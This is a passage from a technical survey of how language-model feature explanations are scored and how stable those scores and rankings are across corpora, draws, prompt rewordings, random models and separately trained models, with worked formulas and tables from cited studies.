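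Shuffling the explanations gives better evidence that they matter. Chen cut 64-token windows from web text at random offsets, so the peak could fall anywhere, which lowered the middle-token prediction's score to 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. It averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real explanation did better for 46 of 49 features, and most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within a window. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Its 0.194 is low, but it is better evidence for the explanations than the 0.838 on the stored fuzzing runs, because so little of it remains when the explanations are shuffled.

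Shortcuts also distort comparisons less than absolute scores. If a cue raises every feature's score by the same amount, the order stays the same. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the web text, and a preregistered test did not show that the cue had reordered the features. The test may be too weak to detect a reordering, and this is still unknown because the cue that Chen planted raised the scores but hardly changed the order.

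Chen also checked a published comparison in which an SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed this cue would have narrowed the gap. Removing the cues hardly changed the difference between the two SAEs, although the rerun had not reproduced the published gap even before they were removed. These results give no evidence that published orderings are wrong, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret without a baseline.

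### Scoring features of an untrained model

A scorer may use an explanation properly and still give a high score to a feature that reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the model's weights from before training, and others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

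In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random versions largely overlapped. This can happen because even an untrained network represents a given token by the same vector each time it occurs, and random weights preserve many of the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a single word. One SAE on an untrained model learned a feature that is active on "papers" and little else, and the feature's explanation correctly names the word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector as a control, the scores fell almost to chance.

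The "papers" explanation is accurate and should score well, but a high score doesn't show that the model learned a concept. An auditor can use such an explanation to tell when a feature is active, but needs other evidence to tell whether the feature reflects something the model learned in training.

Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

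entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation in its exemplars. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models entropy rose in the later layers, but in the random copies it stayed lower. The random copies' features were also harder to explain the more tokens they responded to. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations, and a plain average of the scores hides these features.

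Earlier comparisons of trained and random models gave more support to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues likewise found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from models with random weights. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often stands for a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

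#### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. The first half of an SAE is called the encoder, and the second half, which holds the features' directions, is the decoder. The researchers tried three restrictions, mainly on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features:

- a decoder fixed at random directions
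- a decoder whose directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- an encoder fixed at random weights, with only the activation thresholds and the decoder left to learn

One type of SAE had an average explanation score of 0.88 with the movable decoder and 0.90 when fully trained. On a test that edits facts, such as which country a city is in, it scored 0.73 with the movable decoder and 0.72 when fully trained. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot be used to certify that an SAE has found meaningful features.

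The result is weaker than the word "random" suggests. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still move a long way towards a useful direction. If r is the random starting direction and u is a useful direction at right angles to it, 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder also trains freely in this version, and explanation scores measure when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. With the encoder fixed at random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so randomising the part that the score measures did affect the score.

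Defenders of SAEs can also point out that fully trained SAEs were significantly better than restricted versions at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, at isolating a concept in a single feature in 21 of 30, and at editing facts in 20 of 30. They can also argue that features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer features one at a time. They also tested groups of five, and the best restricted SAEs came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones. They describe their work as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict against SAEs.

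Their experiment with artificial data does not depend on these baselines. They built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those were the most frequently used. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong, at least if the true features are active independently of one another, as they were here.

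The choice of null can reverse a conclusion about a single model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words themselves.

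### Damaging the explanation on purpose

Even with fair passages and a trained model, the formula may not give a wrong explanation a lower score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics on units whose concept was known, using altered versions of the correct labels for which inputs contain that concept. The missing-labels test removed half the positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubled the number of positive labels to imitate one that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score in both tests. To pass, the score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units.

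A high score is harder to interpret when the unit is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the correct explanation fits exactly those 100.

| Labels | Balanced accuracy | Correlation | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 passages) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half removed (50) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Doubled (200) | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Intersection over union is the number of passages that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are active, labelled or both. When the number of labelled passages doubles, the feature is inactive on half the passages that fit the explanation, but balanced accuracy hardly changes because the 100 wrong labels are a tiny share of the 99,900 inactive passages. The same weakness favoured the explanation "the word 'stop'" in tests with random comparison passages.

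In Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments on real units, doubling the labels lowered balanced accuracy for only 54% of units and AUC for only 59%. These are the usual measures for detection and fuzzing. Precision and several other metrics failed the opposite test because they penalized narrow explanations too little. Only correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve clearly passed both tests.

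Correlation passed only when the inputs were an ordinary random sample. When half of them came from the unit's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's method, the correlation score fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. Choi and colleagues' scoring set is weighted even more towards strong activations. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how reliably each metric ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for units whose function is known. Correlation scored 0.88 with random sampling and 0.66 with mixed sampling, where 1 is perfect. They think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations that OpenAI's method had scored highly.

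A metric that passes these tests can still have other faults. Correlation was the best metric in this comparison, yet the middle-token prediction scored 0.732 under it on Neuronpedia's windows. Passing metrics also require many judgments for rare features. A feature active on one passage in 10,000 would appear about ten times in an ordinary sample of 100,000, and someone has to judge whether the explanation fits each of the 100,000 passages.

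### Features that dominate the activations

Another way to damage an explanation is to keep the concept but misstate how strongly the feature responds to it. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made artificial features with explanations that swapped high and middling activations. Yes-or-no tests, which ignore activation strength, scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of 80 features. The researchers' own test scored it higher for all 80. That test gives a language model the explanation and three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and asks the model to rank the passages by activation using only the explanation. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six.

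The test is part of a broader standard, under which an SAE's features should form an "atomic interpretable unit basis". Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept, each concept has one feature, the features cover everything the model represents, none is permanently inactive, and only a few are active at once. Monosemanticity is the first of these five requirements.

Published scores usually average over features as if they all mattered equally. Zhang and Wang instead grouped features by dominance:

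dominance of feature i on an input = its activation / sum of all features' activations

In SAEs with thousands of features, the ten most often active typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Across more than 600 SAEs, explanations of the most dominant quarter of features gave the right order for the three passages 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small overall, but it was about five points in TopK SAEs and absent in two of the seven SAE types. Rankings by activation tend to put dominant features near the top, so the explanations an investigator reads first may be somewhat worse than the catalogue's average score suggests.

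Dominant features were also more likely to be near-duplicates. In a TopK SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They had 316 and 57 activations in total, but were active together only seven times. Yet their output directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations promoted the same target word. Each could have an accurate, high-scoring explanation, and a reader would still mistake them for two separate concepts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A score for a single explanation cannot detect it, because it is a relation between two features.

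### What to report with a score

An explanation score is much easier to interpret if the report also includes:

- **Scores without the explanation.** Chen recommends giving the best result of any rule that ignores the explanation, on the same passages. The score with shuffled explanations should be no higher than that result, and the score with the real ones should be clearly above it.
- **How the software built the passages.** Windows should start at random offsets, and inactive windows should have the same pattern of marks as active ones. For simulation, the report should give the part of the score earned within passages separately.
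- **A metric that penalises both kinds of error.** If a report uses balanced accuracy or AUC because they are cheap, it should add one of the metrics that passed both label tests.
- **Scores for a randomised model,** if the claim is about what the model learned. The report should state what the researchers randomised and how many null runs they did.
- **Separate scores for dominant features,** along with a check for near-duplicates among them.

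Most of this takes little compute. Testing shuffled explanations only requires rerunning the scorer, and 20 null runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Training new SAEs takes more, about 12 hours each on one GPU in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. The two explanations that tied for the "stop" feature are a simple example. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

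## Whether rankings survive a change of settings

Someone who scores explanations has to choose a corpus, a sample of passages and an explainer. If another reasonable choice puts different features at the top, the ranking says more about the choice than about the features. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on SAE features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment, scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one setting at a time:

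- the corpus, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code
- the draw, with five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation scored on the same passages as the original

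They also compared three types of SAE. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

### Measuring stability

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score moves when the setting changes. Suppose the features' stable scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and each new draw adds an error with the same standard deviation. The ICC is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, the lowest value that van der Ben and colleagues count as moderate reliability. If the stable scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same errors would give an ICC of 0.2. A low ICC can therefore mean that the scores are noisy or that the features' stable scores hardly differ.

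The ICC covers all the features, but people usually look at those near the top. For these, van der Ben and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity of two top-k lists, which is another name for their intersection over union. Two lists of ten that share s features have a similarity of s / (20 − s). They then divided by the similarity expected by chance for a pool of N features,

chance = k / (2N − k),

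and called the result the lift. A lift of 1 means that the lists overlap no more than random ones.

The formula gives the similarity of two lists that share k²/N features, the average number that random lists share. The result is slightly below the average similarity of random lists, because similarity rises faster than the number of shared features. With 250 features and lists of ten, the formula gives 0.0204 and the true average is 0.0214, so lifts calculated this way are about 5% too high.

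That error is harmless, but a lift based on short lists is also coarse. Two lists of ten features that share one have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.053, which is a lift of 2.6. A single pair of lists therefore cannot have a lift between 0 and 2.6.

### Reliability of the four scores

The table gives the ICC for each score and setting, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording |
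|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.12 / 0.11 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to its simulation or detection score. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look more robust than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, simulation and detection still had ICCs of about 0.8 or higher, but purity's ICC fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

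Changing the corpus or the draw had a much larger effect, and agreement between rankings was below 0.5 for every score in both cases. For fuzzing, it was below 0.5 under every change. Fuzzing's average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so the scorer could barely tell right marks from wrong ones and the scores gave little basis for a ranking.

Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable score overall, but it is coarse. The scorer gives yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across features within each of the five draws was also about 0.05. The seven features they discuss as examples all have detection scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. When 250 features share so few values, the top ten depends partly on how the software breaks ties. This may be why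 the two explainers agreed well on Pythia's detection scores as a whole (an ICC of 0.75) but shared only one feature in the top ten (a lift of 2.56).

#### Averages and top-ten lists

The next table shows what happened across the five draws. The averages are for Pythia.

| Score | Lowest and highest average | Top-ten lift, Pythia | Top-ten lift, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.12 and 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
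| Detection | 0.61 and 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.99 |
| Fuzzing | 0.53 and 0.54 | 6.19 | 4.52 |
| Purity | 0.30 and 0.62 | 1.68 | 2.22 |

The features at the top were mostly different each time, even though the detection averages hardly moved. A researcher who compared only averages would miss this. On Pythia, two top-twenty lists for detection shared about three features, when chance would give between one and two. Simulation and purity did no better. Fuzzing had the highest lift, with two or three features in common in the top ten, although ties could account for some of this if the software always lists tied features in the same order.

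The averages for simulation and purity, by contrast, changed a great deal from draw to draw. The simulation averages for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Chance can't explain these changes, because if the software had picked passages independently for each feature, the differences would largely have cancelled out over more than 200 features. Something common to all the features must have changed between draws, and it had nearly the same effect on two unrelated models. One possible cause is a shared random seed that picks the same positions from every feature's list of 100 passages.

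An ICC near zero can occur even when the order of the features stays the same, because the ICC drops if every score rises or falls together. A large enough common shift can make it negative. The lift depends only on the order, so a common shift does not affect it. For simulation, the lift was no better than chance on either model, so the top of the ranking itself was unstable.

Testing on too few texts could also have contributed. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a correlation over tokens, but in their published prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text. If they calculated the scores from those numbers, each score is a correlation over a small set of texts. With 20 texts and a true correlation near zero, the standard error is about 0.23, as large as many of the differences in score between features.

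Simulation scores can vary widely even when the explanation barely changes. In all five draws, the explainer described Pythia's feature 2208 in almost the same words, as algebraic equations and similar mathematical expressions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. A researcher who compared only the explanations would have missed the variation in simulation scores.

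#### The share due to the type of SAE

Researchers often use explanation scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore split the variance in each score among the four settings and SAE type. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and SAE type for 2%. The share for SAE type was highest for detection on Apertus, at 15%.

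These percentages leave out differences between features and still add up to about 100, so they only compare the five sources with one another. They also probably understate the effect of SAE type. Features in different SAEs do not correspond, so the share for SAE type can reflect only differences in average scores. The other shares seem to include changes in individual features' scores, since draw and corpus have similar shares even though the averages moved far more between draws than between corpora.

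On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.15 higher for the best type of SAE than for the worst. Switching from the Pile to GitHub code lowered the average score by 0.14. If two papers test different SAEs on different corpora, the choice of corpus alone could therefore produce or hide a gap of this size. A single study that tests both SAEs on the same passages avoids this problem, though it should still repeat the test with new passages.

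### Noise and real dependence on the corpus

A ranking should not change much when a new sample is drawn from the same corpus, but sometimes it should change when the corpus is different. A feature for chess openings may score well on a chess forum and badly on tax law, where it has almost nothing to respond to. The low ICCs for corpus therefore reflect both measurement error and real differences in what the features respond to.

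The explanations for Pythia's feature 7223 seem to reflect a real difference between corpora. They mention bacteria or diseases on three of the corpora and computer viruses on GitHub code, and the simulation scores are all between 0.69 and 0.88. Someone who saw all four explanations might conclude that the feature responds to infection in a broad sense. Feature 4081 on Apertus is harder to interpret. Its explanations are about titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions with "by" on Wikipedia, and comments in assembly code on GitHub.

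Van der Ben and colleagues argue that noise plays a large part, because scores were unreliable even between the Pile and C4, both of which are general text. But their samples were small, at 320,000 tokens (10,000 passages of 32 tokens), and only about half of the active features had ten activating passages to show the explainer. A rare feature's exemplars therefore depended on which passages happened to be sampled. The Transluce catalogue draws its exemplars from about 30,000 times as much web text, so they should change less from one sample to another.

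#### The interpretability illusion

A large sample doesn't help if it contains only one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before language models began writing the explanations. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences from each corpus that activated a neuron most strongly. Like Antverg and Belinkov, they use "neuron" to mean one entry in the list of numbers that a layer outputs, here BERT's last layer.

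For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels showed characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each list alone would have supported a confident explanation. Across the four corpora, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

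The researchers also inspected random directions, which they had no reason to think were meaningful. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, 80% of those for neurons and 14% of lists of random sentences. A clear pattern among the top exemplars is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction for a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from corpus to corpus. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentence furthest along a direction often has neighbours on the same subject that also rank near the top. Finally, some annotators may have seen patterns that were not there, since annotators differed a lot in how many they found.

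Some directions may still have a stable meaning despite the illusion. The researchers divided the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word combinations within a single corpus. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, but that is far more than chance would produce.

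*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect some neurons. It studies neurons that promote a particular next token, which they should do in any context. It also takes their exemplars from the Pile, so that each set spans at least two kinds of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. The top exemplars would then come from that kind of text, however varied the corpus was. Keeping a separate list of exemplars for each kind of text would reveal the patterns the neuron responds to in the others.

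#### Similarity between explanations

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against trying to detect such problems by measuring how similar the explanations from different corpora are. They embedded the explanations and calculated cosine similarities, and the averages were always above 0.8, even when the scores changed a lot.

Feature 63,699 on Apertus suggests that a similarity of 0.8 is also not very high on this scale. Its four explanations have an average similarity of 0.836, yet they concern headings and titles, the physical properties of objects, the attribution of statements, and assembly code. Its simulation scores were fairly steady, between 0.68 and 0.82. A feature's score can therefore stay stable while its explanation changes completely. Feature 2208 showed the opposite pattern, with stable explanations and an unstable score.

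### The stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before drawing conclusions from explanation scores:

1. Choose one setting. They recommend the draw, because it is cheap to vary and often causes the most instability.
2. Run the pipeline several times on the same features, changing only that setting.
3. Calculate the ICC. A value below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable.
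4. Calculate the top-k lift for each pair of runs. A lift below 2 means that the choice of top features is close to chance.
5. If either test fails, do not use the score to compare papers unless their methods have been standardised.

Passing is a minimum requirement because it shows only that a score is repeatable. The explanations can still be wrong, since a pipeline can make the same mistake every time. The test takes modest resources. Five draws for the Pythia features took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours.

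The threshold for lift is too lenient for short lists. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 250 have at least one feature in common 34% of the time, and one is enough to pass. Averaging over the ten pairs from five draws makes a lucky pass less likely, but still requires only about 0.8 shared features per pair. Detection on Pythia passes this part of the check with a lift of 2.09, even though more than nine of its top ten features typically changed. The number of shared features needed for a lift of 2 depends on the pool and the list:

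| Pool | List length | Shared by chance | Shared features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 250 | 20 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 250 | 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 16,384 | 50 | 0.15 | 1 |

The last row uses the full size of the Pythia SAE. In such a large pool, two lists of fifty pass if they share even one feature. A report should therefore give the number of shared features next to the number expected by chance. Someone who plans to read the top fifty explanations needs to know whether 45 of them would reappear or only one, and can't learn this from a pass alone.

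Van der Ben and colleagues also list what a paper should report as a minimum:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how the software selected them
- the number of draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The scorer should be on this list too, because changing only the simulator greatly lowered Choi and colleagues' scores. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, and they tested only one layer per model and between 100 and 267 features per condition. Their experiments show that a standard pipeline can give unstable rankings, but they don't establish how unstable any particular catalogue is.

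### Response rankings and reworded prompts

None of this tests rankings by response. An investigator who has listed the units active on a prompt needs to know whether the list would change if the prompt were reworded without changing its meaning.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) comes close to testing this. Mei and Ma took 1,000 short prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and altered each in six ways. They then used 27 SAEs on eight models to compare which features were active at the end of the same phrase before and after each change. The table again measures overlap by Jaccard similarity.

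| Change to the prompt | Overlap | Active features that became inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distracting instruction in front | 0.36 | 49% |
| Request to restate and answer | 0.39 | 45% |
| Label such as "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 19% |
| Less important words replaced | 0.78 | 13% |

Adding a label replaced nearly half of the active features on the same word, far more than changing "Maya" to "Olivia" did. Pasting a prompt into a template before listing the active features may therefore produce a very different list.

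Much of the change is a response to the added text rather than noise. When Mei and Ma stopped the Pythia model from attending to the inserted sentences, the main changes shrank to less than a tenth of their size. The changes were also consistent. Mei and Ma identified the features that changed most reliably in one direction on some versions of a prompt, and on new versions these features moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features. An investigator could use the same method to find the features that respond to a template and set them aside.

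However, the exact features again depended on the procedure more than the averages did. Mei and Ma tried two versions of their selection rule. Both gave almost the same ranking of how strongly each kind of change affected each SAE, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the sets of features they selected had an overlap of only 0.70.

#### Strong and weak activations

Mei and Ma counted every feature with an activation above zero, so a barely active feature counted as much as the strongest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, show why the distinction matters. They studied SAEs that keep only the k features with the highest values on each input and set the rest to zero. For each feature, they measured

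sensitivity = the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it.

In GPT-2, 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff became inactive when the sentence was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. For example, one feature ranked last of the 128 that the SAE kept, then fell to 155th on a paraphrase with the same content and became inactive. Features near the top of an activation ranking are therefore very likely to stay active, though this does not show that they keep their order.

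Rarely active features were much less sensitive than common ones. In the largest SAE, features active on at least half of all inputs had an average sensitivity of 0.96. For features active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, the average was 0.59, and on a larger set of new texts it was only 0.47, meaning that a rare feature active on one of these texts was more likely than not to be inactive on the paraphrase. Investigators often most want rare features, because they indicate something specific. Many SAE features are rarer still, and Huang and colleagues left those out of the averages because they had too few examples.

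The sensitivity of rare features depends on the SAE and the model. Keeping 128 features per input instead of 32 lowered it from 0.65 to 0.50, though it made the SAE's reconstruction more accurate. The total number of features made little difference. Rare features had a sensitivity of 0.93 or higher in Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 0.65 in Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each whole text before applying the SAE, so sensitivity at a particular word could be different.

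A paraphrase can also remove what a feature responds to. If a feature is active on the word "purchase", it should become inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word with "buy". Low sensitivity is a fault only if the explanation describes a meaning that the paraphrase kept.

#### Attribution and contrast

Lists based on attribution also change with the wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that circuits identified by attribution changed both when they drew new prompts of the same kind and when they rephrased the prompts. An improved attribution method substantially reduced the variation between prompts of the same kind. In their view, rephrasing changes the result because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model itself. If so, a list from one template can be accurate and still leave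 out most of what the model uses for the same task with other templates.

The attribution method's settings also matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested circuits made of connections between components, using a task in which the model must produce a number larger than the one in the prompt. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, combining scores across prompts by the median instead of the sum, and also changing the intervention on the activations, produced a circuit with an overlap score of only 0.086 with the typical one. If the two circuits were the same size, they would share about 16% of their connections.

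Contrast rankings may be more stable because they pool many prompts. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selects features for five personality traits by comparing how often they are active on the two sides of 500 pairs of texts. When a language model paraphrased every pair, changing the wording considerably but keeping the meaning, all five features still met the selection criteria. The extraversion feature, for instance, was active on 446 texts on one side and 148 on the other, a difference of 298 against a threshold of 80.

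This shows that the chosen features do not depend on particular phrases, but other features might have larger differences on the paraphrased texts and so rank above them. None of these studies compares the top fifty neurons for a prompt with the top fifty for its paraphrases, which is the comparison a user of a tool like Monitor would most want. The user can make it by running a few paraphrases and counting how many of the original fifty reappear.

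## Whether rankings carry over between models and training runs

Explaining every unit in a model takes enough work that people want to reuse the results. The public catalogue Neuronpedia alone offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. But a label for neuron 512 in one model can't be reused for neuron 512 in another, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Which neuron ends up with which function depends on the random weights at the start of training. Researchers therefore have to work out which units correspond before they can compare rankings or transfer explanations between two models.

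### Matching neurons by correlation

To compare neurons in two models, researchers usually run both models on the same text and correlate the activations. The table shows invented activations for one neuron in model A and three neurons in model B.

| Token | A, neuron 512 | B, neuron 512 | B, neuron 77 | B, neuron 903 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 8 | 0 | 4 | −12 |
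| in | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| May | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| **Correlation with A's 512** | | −0.53 | 0.92 | −1.00 |

Model A's neuron has an average activation of 2, so its deviations from the average are −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0. The deviations for B's neuron 77 are 0, −1, 3, −1 and −1. The products of the paired deviations add up to 22, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for A's neuron and 12 for B's, so the correlation is 22 / √(48 × 12) ≈ 0.92. B's own neuron 512 is a bad match for A's neuron.

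Neuron 903 would rank last of the three by signed correlation, but in a gated model it is the best match. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's up-projection weights and its output vector leaves its contribution to the residual stream unchanged, so two separately trained models can contain the same neuron with these signs reversed. For gated models, it makes sense to compare absolute correlations and, when the correlation is negative, to swap the explanations for the two polarities.

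Real comparisons use millions of tokens because each neuron has tens of thousands of possible partners, and on a short text some of them will correlate strongly with it by chance.

### Neurons in separately trained models

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used matching itself to rank neurons. They trained three translation models on separate thirds of a dataset, from different random weights, and gave each neuron a score:

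score = highest correlation with any neuron in another model

The idea was that anything that matters for translation should appear in every model. The models were LSTMs, a type of network that transformers have since largely replaced, and a "neuron" was one entry of the network's internal state.

Setting the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking to zero, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The researchers also ranked neurons using a single model, by how much their activations varied or how far they lay from the mean. The top 50 in each of these rankings shared fewer than five neurons with the cross-model top 50, compared with about one expected by chance, and removing neurons in these orders did less damage. Recurrence across models was therefore a better sign of importance than either single-model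 statistic. The study didn't test attribution, which would have been a stronger baseline.

#### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked how many neurons recur at all. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. To allow for chance, they also matched each neuron against random mixtures of the other model's neurons, which contain the same information but don't single out any one neuron:

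excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture

Both terms are averages over the other four models. A neuron with values of 0.8 and 0.2 has an excess of 0.6, while one with 0.9 and 0.5 has an excess of only 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

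These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Many responded to a single word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to medical text or to places in Canada.

The share of neurons that pass depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues admit there is no principled way to choose it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on partly trained versions of GPT-2 small. At the latest of their three checkpoints, 11.33% of neurons passed with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6.

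Suppose an investigator has flagged fifty neurons in one model and wants to find them in another that differs only in its random seed. If the fifty are typical, one or two will have a counterpart by Gurnee and colleagues' standard. Flagged neurons may have counterparts somewhat more often, since universal neurons tend to have large weights and to activate rarely but strongly. Even a close counterpart may rank differently, because the second model may divide the same function among several near-duplicates, each with a smaller effect. Explanations of the neurons without counterparts can't be transferred one by one, although the second model may well represent the same concepts across groups of neurons.

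Rankings are more likely to carry over within a single training run, where each neuron keeps its index. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of universal neurons, meaning those with a counterpart in another model, were still universal at the next checkpoint. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers. This doesn't show that the neurons still did the same thing.

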